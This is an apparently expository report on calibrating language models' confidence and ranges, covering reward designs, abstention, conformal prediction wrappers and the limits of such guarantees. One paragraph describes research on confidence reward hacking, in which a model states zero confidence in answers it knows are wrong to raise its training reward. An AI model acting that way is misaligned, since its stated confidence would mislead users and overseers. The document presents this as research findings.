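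Averages can hide this failure. When He and colleagues pooled all the questions, the larger model's shortfall was only 0.001, but someone who asked it mainly for obscure facts would see a much larger shortfall.

Some models respond to a threshold without any special training. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and three open-weight models a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. In one part, the models had to choose an answer, rate their confidence and give the answer only if their confidence was above a stated threshold. Whether they declined depended on both their confidence and the threshold. In another part, Kumaran and colleagues shifted the activations of one model, Gemma 3, towards the pattern typical of high-confidence answers, and it declined less often. Shifting them the other way made it decline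 more often. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, declined only 4 percent of questions when it was free to do so, and they left it out of their analysis. So at least some models already have a usable signal of confidence, and training can build on it.

### Training a stated confidence

A model could also state how likely its answer is to be right and leave the user, or a program, to compare that figure with the target. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a method called RLCR. If a model gives an answer with confidence c, its reward is

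correct − (c − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90 percent confidence earns 0.99 points if it is right and loses 0.81 if it is wrong. For an answer with a chance q of being right, the average reward is highest when the model states a confidence of exactly q, and it then equals q². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and being honest about its chances.

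A small change to the reward can undo this. If the squared term counts double, the best average reward for an answer with a 25 percent chance of being right is 0.25 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or −0.125. The model could do better by stating zero confidence in an answer it knows is wrong, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, and found it in training on real question collections. They also prove that averaging the exam rule over many targets produces rewards without this weakness. RLCR's reward is one of them, so RLCR in effect trains a model for every target at once, though none is mentioned.

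Damani and colleagues measured the calibration error of a 7-billion-parameter model, which is the average gap between its stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right. After ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, the model was right 63 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. These figures add up to 1, as we would expect if the model stated full confidence in nearly every answer. With RLCR, its accuracy was 62 percent and its calibration error was 0.03.

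He and colleagues compared RLCR with RLEC by keeping only the RLCR answers whose stated confidence reached the target. For the 30-billion-parameter models, the average shortfall across the eight collections was slightly smaller with RLEC (0.083 against 0.092), and RLEC also scored higher overall. For the 4-billion-parameter models, RLEC had a larger advantage in shortfall (0.114 against 0.156), but this probably comes from a counting rule. When a model declines every question at some target, He and colleagues count its accuracy there as zero. A model that does so at 90 percent gets an average shortfall of at least 0.090, and RLCR's smaller model had at least that much on all eight collections, even school maths. But a model that gives no answers hasn't exceeded the error bound. If those cases counted as zero shortfall, the averages would be about 0.10 for RLEC and 0.07 for RLCR.

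RLEC does allow finer control than RLCR. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, so a program couldn't use it to distinguish a target of 82 percent from one of 88 percent.

### Training that causes overconfidence

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also make a model overconfident, even when its reward is designed to encourage honesty. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of events that are partly random. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. This is a proper score, so honest probabilities earn the most on average.

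Suppose an event happens 80 percent of the time, and half the answers in a group put its probability at 80 percent and half at 90 percent. The higher prediction scores 0.12 points more when the event happens and 0.69 points less when it doesn't, so on average it scores about 0.04 points less (0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.69 ≈ −0.04). But after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the higher-scoring half of the group always gets an advantage of +1 and the other half −1, however large the gap between their scores. The 90 percent prediction is in the higher-scoring half four times out of five, so its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards 90 percent, and then towards even higher predictions for the same reason.

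In Bereket and Leskovec's simulation, the model ended up giving 99 percent to any kind of event that happened more than half the time and 1 percent to the others. They then trained Qwen3-4B on results from real experiments to predict whether switching off a particular gene would have a strong effect on cells. The calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and 0.04 without dividing by the standard deviation. Two other training methods that don't divide by it did equally well. Accuracy was 67 or 68 percent in every version, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

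### Rewards for ranges

A 90 percent range runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the pinball loss can train a model to estimate each one separately. For the 95th percentile, the loss is 0.95 times the distance between the estimate and the truth when the truth is higher, and 0.05 times the distance when it is lower. If the top of the homeowner's range is 120,000 dollars, a bill of 130,000 gives a loss of 9,500, while a bill of 110,000 gives a loss of 500. The average loss is lowest when the bill has a 5 percent chance of exceeding the top of the range. The same is true of the interval score, which adds a penalty for misses to the width of the range. For other percentiles, the weights in the pinball loss change accordingly. *Toward More Robust Quantile Conformal Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) cautions that the pinball loss doesn't ensure the right coverage on limited data.

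The interval score is a multiple of the sum of the pinball losses at the two ends of the range. For a 90 percent range, the multiple is 20. A developer could put a different level in each prompt and reward the model with the negative of either the interval score or the plain sum. The plain sum would probably give steadier training, for the same reason that RLEC shrinks its penalties. At the 99 percent level, the interval score adds 200 points for each unit by which the truth falls outside the range. The plain sum adds 1 point per unit at every level and instead gives width less weight as the level rises.

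Dividing by the standard deviation would also cause a problem here. Suppose half the answers in a group give a narrow range and the other half a wide range that always contains the bill. When the bill falls inside both, the narrow range scores better and gets an advantage of +1. When the bill falls well outside the narrow range, the wide one gets +1. Training would therefore favour the narrow range as long as it contained the bill more than half the time, whether the user asked for 80 percent or 99.

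The closest experiment to training ranges rewards a model for the spread of its repeated guesses. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, call their method Distribution-Aware Reward. The model makes 12 guesses for each question, and the method scores them together:

score = −(average distance from the truth) + ½ × (average distance between guesses)

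The second average covers all pairs, including each guess paired with itself. Each guess's reward is then the amount by which the group's score would fall without it.

In Park and colleagues' example, the true value is 5 and the guesses are 3, 4 and 8. Together they score −0.89, and each guess is rewarded by how much it raises that score. Without the 8, the score would be −1.25, so the 8 gets 0.36 points. The 4 also gets 0.36. Without the 3, the score would be −1.00, so the 3 gets only 0.11, although it is closer to the truth than the 8. The 8 gets more because it is the only guess above the true value. A reward based on each guess's own error would rank it last.

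Park and colleagues trained separate versions of a 4-billion-parameter model for five tasks, such as predicting how much memory a program will use or how well a molecule dissolves in water. They used the repeated guesses to build ranges meant to contain the correct answer 90 percent of the time, then measured how far the actual rate was from 90 percent. The average gap was 3 percentage points with Distribution-Aware Reward, 15 after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, and 42 after reinforcement learning that rewarded each guess for its own accuracy. That last kind of training makes the guesses nearly identical. On the memory task, their standard deviation was 0.002 bytes, while the average error was about 30,000 bytes.

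Park and colleagues calculated these figures after rescaling the spread of the guesses, which they did for all the methods. Without this correction, the ranges would have been far too narrow even with the new reward. On the three tasks about molecules, the standard deviation of the guesses was between about an eighth and a third of the typical error before rescaling, when the two should be about equal. The new reward seems to help mainly by making the guesses spread out more on questions where the errors are larger, so that a single correction works for all the questions. The guesses may have stayed too close together partly because Park and colleagues kept GRPO's division by the standard deviation, though they didn't test this.

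This method never puts the level in the prompt, and other recent work also leaves it out. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) trains a model to spread probability over categories of program speed, and *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) trains the probabilities a model gives to the digits of a number. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, train a model to list several possible answers, such as three diagnoses for a patient, with a confidence for each. They point out that the list contains a fixed number of likely answers and isn't guaranteed to cover any particular share of the probability.

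A program can calculate a range at any level from a full probability distribution, so a developer may not need to train each level separately. But the homeowner who types "give me a 90 percent range" into a chat window gets the range the model writes in its reply, and none of these methods trains the model to write such ranges.

### Calibration on new subjects

Nobody is likely to train a model on every subject its users ask about, so the skill has to carry over to new subjects. With RLCR it carries over only in part. The model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA had a calibration error of 0.03 on similar questions but 0.21 on six other datasets. An error of 0.21 could mean, for example, that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right about 59 percent of the time. That error was still much lower than the 0.46 of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning or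 the 0.40 of the original model. Their model trained on maths had an error of 0.10 on maths and 0.25 elsewhere.

Showing the maths model 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning lowered the error on other subjects to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 51 to 44 percent.

After Explicit Risk Thresholding failed, Wu and colleagues had a more encouraging result with another method. They trained the same small model to state its confidence on maths problems, using rewards much like RLCR's, and then tested it on the factual questions in SimpleQA. The model's calibration error was similar to that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading models in 2025, although it answered far fewer questions correctly.

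Calibration error and the shortfall from a target measure different things, so this result need not conflict with RLEC's failure on almost the same questions. A model that gets one question in twenty right and states 5 percent confidence nearly every time has a calibration error close to zero. A user who asks it for 90 percent accuracy receives only the few answers that it gives with high confidence. If most of those are wrong, accuracy falls far below the target, but they are too few to affect the calibration error much.

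All these experiments used fairly small open-weight models, and larger ones might transfer the skill better. RLEC's larger model had smaller shortfalls than its smaller one on several collections, but on SimpleQA-Verified the shortfall decreased only from 0.381 to 0.368.

For renovation costs, the most direct remedy would be to train on renovations whose final bills are known. *Future-as-Label* (2026) does something similar for news events. A 32-billion-parameter model predicts probabilities from the information available at one date, then is rewarded using a logarithmic score once the outcomes are known. A version for building work would need thousands of job descriptions written before the work began, each matched with what the owner eventually paid.

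## Can a statistical wrapper guarantee the requested level?

A few dozen finished renovations are enough to correct a model's ranges, though too few to train a model on. A program can ask the model about the finished jobs, compare its ranges with the final bills, and use the errors to adjust each new range before the user sees it. Engineers call such a program a wrapper, because it changes the model's answers but not the model. Conformal prediction, which works this way, guarantees the requested coverage even if the model's own ranges are poor, but only on average and only if the new jobs are like the old ones.

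### Correcting ranges with past errors

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Collect n questions with known answers (the calibration set) and ask the model for a range for each.
2. Score each question by how far the true value lies outside the range. If it lies inside, the score is minus the distance to the nearer end.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and pick the one in position (1 − alpha)(n + 1), rounded up.
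4. For every new question, move both ends of the model's range outwards by that score, or inwards if it is negative.

Suppose a service has scores from 19 finished renovations. Sorted, in thousands of dollars, they are −22, −18, −15, −13, −12, −9, −8, −6, −5, −3, −1, 2, 4, 6, 9, 11, 13, 14 and 31. Eleven are negative, so the model's own ranges contained only 11 of the 19 bills. For 90 percent coverage, the service uses the score at position 0.9 × 20 = 18, which is 14. It therefore extends the homeowner's range by 14,000 dollars at each end, from 80,000–120,000 dollars to 66,000–134,000.

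Her own job also has a score, although nobody will know it until the bill arrives. If her job and the other 19 are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely, her score is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest. The corrected range misses her bill only if her score is higher than the 18th smallest of the other 19, which would make it the largest or second largest of all 20. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10 percent, so the range has a 90 percent chance of containing her bill.

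The n + 1 in step 3 counts the new job as well as the old ones. For 90 percent coverage with ten past jobs, the rule picks the tenth score, because the new score would stay at or below the ninth only 9 times in 11, or 82 percent of the time.

Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019), in *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, prove that coverage is at least the requested level and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1/(n + 1) above it. With ties, coverage can exceed that upper bound.

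The argument makes no assumption about how the model produced its ranges, so the same kind of correction could restore coverage both for the rough estimates in FermiEval and for the population statistics that Hobor and colleagues used. But the guarantee covers only how often the ranges contain the truth. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds even if the scores are random noise, although the results are then useless.

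### What the average covers

The 90 percent is an average over all new jobs, so coverage can still be lower for old houses than for kitchens. A service with enough past jobs of both kinds can calibrate each kind separately.

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets that the service might have collected. If many services each picked 19 past jobs at random, their coverage would average 90 percent. But each service applies its own correction to all its customers, so one that happened to pick 19 easy jobs would give ranges that are too narrow. About 8 percent of these services would have long-run coverage below 80 percent.

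Vladimir Vovk derived the exact distribution of a service's long-run coverage, which Angelopoulos and Bates also give. It is a beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l is alpha × (n + 1), rounded down. With 100 calibration questions at the 90 percent level, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a service could easily end up at 87 or 93 percent. With 1,000 questions, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, coverage is typically between 88 and 92 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the lower tail of this distribution to measure the risk that a calibration set leads to low coverage, since the usual guarantee controls only the mean.

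A service can reduce the risk that its long-run coverage is below 90 percent by choosing a higher score. With 100 questions, the standard rule uses the 91st-lowest score. Using the 96th instead lowers that risk to about 2.4 percent, but it makes every range wider.

High coverage levels need large calibration sets. For 99 percent coverage, the position 0.99 × (n + 1) can't be larger than n, the number of calibration questions, so n must be at least 99. With exactly 99 questions, the correction is the largest score, so one outlier can determine the width of every range. With fewer, no finite correction can guarantee 99 percent coverage, and the method returns an infinite range. A 99.9 percent range needs at least 999 questions. *TabReliBench* (2026), a test of models that make predictions from tables of data, found infinite ranges in practice and warns that readers must weigh better coverage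 against them. Even one infinite range makes the average width infinite.

### Fitting the width to the job

Extending every range by the same 14,000 dollars at each end is crude. A small kitchen job with a range of 9,000 to 11,000 dollars would get a corrected range of −5,000 to 25,000 dollars. For a mansion, the same correction might make almost no difference.

One remedy is to divide each score by the width of the model's range before sorting. If the 18th scaled score is 0.35, the wrapper moves each end outwards by 35 percent of that width. The homeowner's range is still $66,000 to $134,000, but the kitchen's is now $8,300 to $11,700. The same proof works because the scaled scores of exchangeable jobs are also exchangeable.

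Scaling helps only if the model gives wider ranges for harder jobs, which models did to some extent when forecasting the news. Angelopoulos and Bates list other measures of difficulty a wrapper could use, such as how much several models disagree. Romano and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the usual version of scaling, which trains a second model to predict the size of the errors. If all cases are equally hard, the predictions add noise and the ranges get wider. If the second model is trained on cases that the main model has already fitted closely, it learns from errors that are too small.

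Their own method, conformalized quantile regression, divides the past cases into two parts. They use one part to train a model with the pinball loss to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles for each case. They use the other part to correct those percentiles with the four steps above. The correction is still the same for every case, but it can be small because the percentiles already adapt to each case.

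Romano and colleagues compared the methods at the 90 percent level on 11 datasets, including medical spending and bicycle rentals, each rescaled so that the average size of the outcomes was 1. With neural networks, the average width was 2.16 for fixed-width ranges, 1.81 for scaled ranges and 1.40 for conformalized quantile regression. All three covered almost exactly 90 percent of outcomes. Without the correction, the ranges between the predicted percentiles covered 88.5 percent and were slightly wider than with it, at 1.49.

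A service with several hundred finished renovations could do the same. It could train a small program to predict the percentiles from the model's range, the age of the house and the number of searches the model made. It could then calibrate the program's predictions on jobs left out of the training.

The standard guarantee also allows all the misses to fall on the same side. A homeowner on a tight budget cares much more about a bill above the range than one below it. Romano and colleagues describe a version that corrects each end separately, so that at most 5 percent of bills lie above the range and at most 5 percent below. This stronger guarantee increased the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

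### Any level the user names

A wrapper can handle any requested level if it always asks the model for the same kind of range, say 90 percent, and stores the whole sorted list of scores. It then looks up the position for the level the user wants. With the 19 scores above, the homeowner could get any of these ranges:

| Requested level | Position in the list | Correction (dollars) | Corrected range (dollars) |
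|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10th | −3,000 | 83,000–117,000 |
| 80% | 16th | 11,000 | 69,000–131,000 |
| 90% | 18th | 14,000 | 66,000–134,000 |
| 95% | 19th | 31,000 | 49,000–151,000 |
| 99% | beyond the list | none | no finite range |

A negative correction can leave a narrow range empty. At the 50 percent level, the kitchen range of 9,000 to 11,000 dollars would end up with a lower limit of 12,000 and an upper limit of 8,000. *TabReliBench* also describes this problem, and scaled scores make it less likely.

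The wrapper could instead prompt the model for a range at the user's level, which would use any information the model has about how 80 and 95 percent ranges should differ. But it would need a separate list of scores for each level, so a request for 93 percent would mean running all the calibration questions again.

The service should also keep the questions and their true answers. The scores describe one version of the model with one prompt, so when the developer updates the model, the service has to ask the questions again and calculate new scores.

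### Levels chosen afterwards

Suppose the homeowner asks for 95 percent, sees a range of $49,000 to $151,000, finds it too wide to plan with, and asks for 80 percent instead. The guarantee for each range in the table is valid only if she picks the level before seeing the range.

For example, a service's 80 percent ranges might contain the bill for 95 percent of kitchens and 65 percent of old houses. With equal numbers of each, the average is 80 percent, as promised. But suppose all customers first ask for 95 percent ranges. Kitchen owners get fairly narrow ranges and keep them, while owners of old houses get very wide ones and switch to 80 percent. Everyone with an 80 percent range then owns an old house, so those ranges contain the bill only 65 percent of the time.

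A service can cause a similar problem by studying its calibration scores and then advertising whichever level gives attractively narrow ranges. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, solve this by making the guarantee hold for all levels at once. They first calculate a safety margin:

margin = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails for at least one level. With 1,000 calibration questions and δ at 5 percent, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so to guarantee 90 percent coverage the wrapper must use the score for 94.3 percent, which is the 943rd score instead of the 901st. With 100 questions, the margin is 13.6 points, so the service can't guarantee any level above about 86 percent.

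But this guarantee covers only levels chosen from the calibration data. The owners of old houses choose their levels based on their own ranges, so the guarantee would not protect them.

Work from 2025 lets the choice of error level depend on the user's own case as well. It uses e-values, which are non-negative numbers whose average is at most 1 when the assumptions hold. One e-value is the error on the new case divided by the average error over all the cases, including the new one. If the cases are exchangeable, this ratio averages exactly 1, so it can reach 10 or more at most one time in ten. A range containing every value that keeps the ratio below 10 therefore covers the true value at least 90 percent of the time.

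*E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that a guarantee still holds when users choose the level after seeing the data. If each miss counts as one divided by the allowed miss rate, the average count per range is at most 1. A miss therefore counts as 20 on a range labeled 95 percent and 5 on one labeled 80 percent. *Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) uses the same property to produce nested sets and lets the user choose one after seeing them all.

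This is still an average, and a weaker one than most users would expect. Suppose half of the customers own kitchens, keep their 95 percent ranges and never have a miss. The other half own old houses and switch to 80 percent. The guarantee would still allow those 80 percent ranges to miss 40 percent of the time, because 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1.

The ranges can also be very wide. If the errors follow a normal curve and the calibration set is large, an ordinary 90 percent conformal range extends about 2.1 times the average error on each side of the estimate, while a range based on the ratio above extends about 10 times. Other e-values may give narrower ranges, but e-values would be hard to avoid altogether. *Post-Hoc Large-Sample Statistical Inference* (2026) cites a proof that every p-value that stays valid for levels chosen afterwards is the inverse of an e-value.

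### Fixing the width and reporting the coverage

A user who wants an estimate within 5 percent has already fixed the width, so the service can only tell her how likely the estimate is to meet it. If the same tolerance applies to every job, the service can count how often past estimates met it. For example, if the model's estimates were within 5 percent of the final bill for 64 of 200 past jobs, the service can tell the homeowner that such estimates are within 5 percent about 32 percent of the time, give or take 6 or 7 percentage points.

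The acceptable size can differ from case to case. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who needs a short list of possible diagnoses but could accept a longer one for an unusual patient. The method starts with a rule for the maximum length of the list. For each patient, it finds the highest confidence level at which the list is short enough. It also reports an estimate of the average coverage, which it calculates by treating each calibration case in turn as the new patient and averaging the miss rates that the rule would have required.

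This method also uses e-values because the level depends on the case. Its main guarantee relies on an approximation that works best when the level varies little from patient to patient, though an appendix derives a related guarantee without the approximation. Gauthier and colleagues designed the method for finite lists of labels, so it doesn't directly apply to ranges of numbers.

### Certified thresholds for answering

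A wrapper can also help a user who sets an accuracy target. It scores each answer's uncertainty and passes on only the answers that score below a threshold. It chooses that threshold by measuring how many errors each possible threshold lets through on past questions.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) does this with a method called CIC. It starts with a calibration set of questions, the model's answer to each question, and a mark of right or wrong for each answer. Dong and Shinnou compute the uncertainty score by sampling ten answers per question and measuring how much their meanings differ. The service also has to choose K possible thresholds before it looks at the marks.

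For each threshold, the method counts the answers that would pass and the errors among them. The observed error rate isn't enough, because it could be low by luck, so the method calculates an upper bound on the true rate. One option is the Hoeffding bound, where m is the number of passing answers:

upper bound = errors / m + √(ln(K/δ) / (2m))

The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually tighter. It is the true error rate at which the chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer, would be δ/K. The method picks the loosest threshold whose bound is no higher than the allowed error rate. If no threshold qualifies, it reports that it can't meet the target.

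Suppose there are 1,000 calibration questions and ten thresholds, the user allows a 10 percent error rate, and δ is 5 percent. One threshold passes 600 answers, of which 54 are wrong. Its observed error rate is 9 percent, but its Clopper–Pearson bound is about 12 percent, so it fails. A stricter threshold passes 400 answers, of which 24 are wrong. Its observed error rate is 6 percent and its Clopper–Pearson bound is just under 10 percent, so it qualifies. It would fail under the Hoeffding bound, which would be about 14 percent.

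Each bound has at most a 0.5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the ten is too low is at most 5 percent. If none is too low, any threshold the method picks meets the target. The uncertainty score doesn't have to be a calibrated probability for this to work, and a poor score only reduces the number of answers that pass.

### The answers given up

Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, all now old, and repeated each test with 100 random splits of the data. These are the results for three of the models on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, with the Clopper–Pearson bound:

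| Model | Errors when answering everything | Answer rate, 10% errors allowed | Answer rate, 5% errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 52% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 94% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 99.9% | 62% |

The error rate among the answers given averaged 8.6 to 9.0 percent at the 10 percent limit and 3.8 to 4.2 percent at the 5 percent limit. For Qwen2.5 3B, however, the method found no acceptable threshold at the 5 percent limit in 34 of the 100 splits. A TriviaQA answer counted as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that automatic marking is.

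The experiments also don't quite match the proof. Dong and Shinnou left out the division by K, arguing that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold, so they could test the thresholds in a fixed order. But a test in a fixed order has to stop at the first failure, while their algorithm checks every threshold and keeps the last one that passes. The proved guarantee therefore doesn't cover these results, though most of them are within the limits.

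One exception was Vicuna 13B at the 5 percent limit on multiple-choice common-sense questions. The method found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and errors in those averaged 5.5 percent. Even with the correct procedure, finding no threshold counts as a success under the guarantee. If that happens often, the few thresholds found may come mostly from calibration sets that had unusually few errors by chance.

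Small calibration sets can make strict limits impossible to certify. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, using the models' stated confidence and 200 calibration questions per set. With 20 percent errors allowed, only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and question set got a certified threshold. Those three answered 99.8, 93.3 and 43.6 percent of the questions. With 10 percent allowed, none got one, even though the best model had an error rate of only 8.2 percent when it answered all the school science questions. That was too close to the limit for 200 calibration questions to show that it was below it.

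Weak confidence signals made this worse. Every model's median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent on both sets, and for many models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones hardly better than chance. Shen proves that rescaling the confidence can't help if it preserves the order of the scores, because thresholds would still select the same groups of answers.

### Errors among all questions

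Some methods limit a different error rate. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, limit the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, counting the questions the model declines in the total. Their uncertainty score needs only one answer per question, so it takes less compute than sampling ten. The score is an average over the tenth of the answer's tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability.

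The threshold comes from the same ranking argument as split conformal prediction. With 300 calibration problems and a limit of 6.5 percent, 0.065 × 301 rounds down to 19. The wrapper sorts the scores of the wrong answers and sets the threshold at the 19th smallest, so at most 18 wrong answers pass. The expected share of new problems that get a wrong answer is then at most 19/301, or 6.3 percent. Like the coverage guarantee, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

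An 8-billion-parameter model that Chen and Li had trained answered 38.8 percent of a set of hard maths problems correctly and 41.8 percent incorrectly. With the threshold, these figures fell to 18.0 and 6.5 percent. About 73 percent of the answers it still gave were correct, far below the 90 percent a user might ask for. Certifying 90 percent accuracy requires much more evidence. With ten thresholds and δ at 10 percent, Chen and Li calculate that at least 44 calibration answers must pass the threshold, even if all of them are correct.

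Chen and Li also argue that developers should train a model only to solve problems and leave declining to the wrapper. They tested this by giving every model the same kind of calibrated threshold and a limit of about 4,000 tokens. The model trained with ordinary rewards had the best balance of correct over wrong answers in all twelve comparisons with models trained to avoid mistakes, though several of the differences on the harder problems could be due to chance. The competing models were trained with fixed penalties, so the experiment doesn't test training with a target in the prompt.

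### Vaguer answers instead of none

A model that isn't sure of a detail could also give a less specific answer. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) split a long answer into single claims and ask the model how confident it is in each. If its confidence in a claim is below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions. The wrapper keeps the most specific version that passes, and removes the claim only if none does. For example, an exact date of birth might become a month and year, or just a decade.

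Goren and colleagues choose the threshold using a calibration set. For each claim in the set, they find the lowest threshold at which the selected version would be correct, which is zero if the claim is already correct. They then sort these values and take the one at the position that matches the user's target, much as split conformal prediction does with its scores. The error rate on new answers should stay within a small margin of the target, with high probability.

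Goren and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2 and four open-weight models, which wrote biographies and answered questions in 38 subject areas. They compared replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones to deleting them, for the same amount of information kept. Averaged over the range of possible thresholds, replacement gave error rates about 21 percent lower on the biographies and 13 percent lower on the other questions. When they set thresholds for particular targets, the average error rate was close to each target, but individual runs varied. They attribute the variation to the small calibration sets, which had only about 55 prompts each for the biographies.

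## Which bounds can no method meet?

More calibration data would make the results of these wrappers more consistent, but a service can't meet some bounds however much data it collects. For instance, it can't give the homeowner a useful range with a guarantee for her house alone, and a wrapper can't supply facts that the model lacks.

### A guarantee for every single house

The homeowner wants a range with a 90 percent chance of containing the bill for a house exactly like hers. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that a method that makes no assumptions cannot promise this for every case and still give useful ranges.

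Suppose a service has records of 1,000 renovations, and only one job in a million involves a house with her exact combination of age, size, soil and wiring. The records almost certainly include no such house. Now imagine two worlds that differ only in what it costs to renovate houses like hers. In the first, they cost about as much as other old houses. In the second, their bills are equally likely to be any amount from zero to a billion dollars. The service would almost certainly have the same records in both worlds, so it would give her the same range. To contain 90 percent of the possible bills in the second world, its ranges for such houses must average about 900 million dollars in width. A method that guarantees this coverage in every possible world must therefore give equally wide ranges in the first. The same argument works with a trillion dollars or any larger amount, so no finite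 width is enough.

Vovk's theorem applies to cases so detailed that no two are exactly alike. For almost every such case, a method that meets the 90 percent guarantee must return an infinitely wide range at least 90 percent of the time.

If exactly the same case comes up often, a service can calibrate on those repeats alone, and the theorem doesn't apply. The service can also assume, for instance, that bills follow a straight-line formula with normally distributed errors. Lei and Wasserman show that if outcomes change smoothly from one case to the next, their method gets close to the requested coverage for each case as the number of records grows. But the service can't confirm from its records that costs change smoothly among houses like hers, where opening one wall might double the bill.

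A service could make a weaker promise, such as 90 percent coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of all jobs, including groups that nobody has thought of. It can keep this promise by giving everyone 99 percent ranges, because even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the jobs, that group's miss rate is only 10 percent. Barber and colleagues proved that when no two cases are exactly alike, no method can keep the promise with ranges that are meaningfully narrower on average. If the errors follow a normal curve, 99 percent ranges are about 57 percent wider than 90 percent ones. To protect every group that makes up at least 1 percent of the jobs, the service would have to give everyone 99.9 percent ranges.

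Services can do much better if they name the groups in advance. Vovk calibrates each group on its own past cases, which works because a group, unlike a single house, has many of them. But this requires every job to belong to exactly one group, and the homeowner's house may belong to several because it is old, large and built of brick.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, handle overlapping groups. For any finite list of groups, their method has at least the requested coverage in each one, and the excess is at most

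number of groups / ((n + 1) × the group's share of all jobs)

where n is the number of past jobs. With five groups and 1,000 past jobs, coverage for a group that makes up a tenth of them is between 90 and 95 percent. With only 100 past jobs the formula allows an excess of almost 50 points, which is no limit at all, so the ranges could be much wider than necessary.

The list of groups also has to be simple relative to the amount of data. A service might want to guarantee coverage among the jobs most similar to each new one. Barber and colleagues show that if the service has only 100 past jobs and describes each by 201 or more numbers, guaranteeing coverage for every sizeable neighbourhood of similar jobs can be as hard as guaranteeing it for every group.

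### More accuracy than the model has

An accuracy target has a limit that follows from simple counting. Let m be the share of answers that are wrong when the model answers everything, alpha the largest share of wrong answers the user allows, and d the share of questions the model declines. At best, every question it declines is one it would have got wrong. Among the questions it answers, at most a share alpha may be wrong. Therefore

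m ≤ d + alpha × (1 − d)

and rearranging gives the least share it must decline:

d ≥ (m − alpha) / (1 − alpha)

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, applies this formula to language models. On one task, finding names in news articles, Qwen2.5 72B had an error rate of 24 percent, counting partly correct answers as partial errors. To lower that rate to 10 percent, it must decline at least (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 15.6 percent, of cases. If every answer were either right or wrong, a model with 24 wrong answers in 100 would have to decline 15.6 of the wrong ones, leaving 8.4 errors among 84.4 answers. A 3-billion-parameter model had an error rate of 42 percent and would have to decline at least 35.6 percent of cases.

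A real model has to decline more than this minimum, because it can't pick out its own errors perfectly. If only half of the declined answers would have been wrong, the 1 in the denominator becomes 0.5, and the larger model has to decline 35 percent. If a model's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, declining some questions doesn't lower its error rate on the rest, so it can meet the target only by declining everything.

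More calibration data or a tighter statistical test leaves m unchanged. A stronger model or a useful search tool can lower it, and so can vaguer answers of the kind that Goren and colleagues tested. Kotte calculated the minimum for eight datasets, averaging the error rates of five models. These are five of them:

| Task | Errors when answering everything | Least share declined, 10% errors allowed |
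|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from documents | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Names in news articles | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| TriviaQA | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Kotte then tried to certify a confidence threshold in 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target error rate, with targets from 5 to 20 percent. The six open-weight models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and all are now old. Kotte could certify a threshold in 51 combinations with the Hoeffding bound and in 80, or 11 percent, with a betting test. The betting test worked in only 8 of the 628 combinations where errors varied most from question to question. The thresholds it certified were reliable, with only 1 of 409 exceeding its target on the test questions across five random splits of the data.

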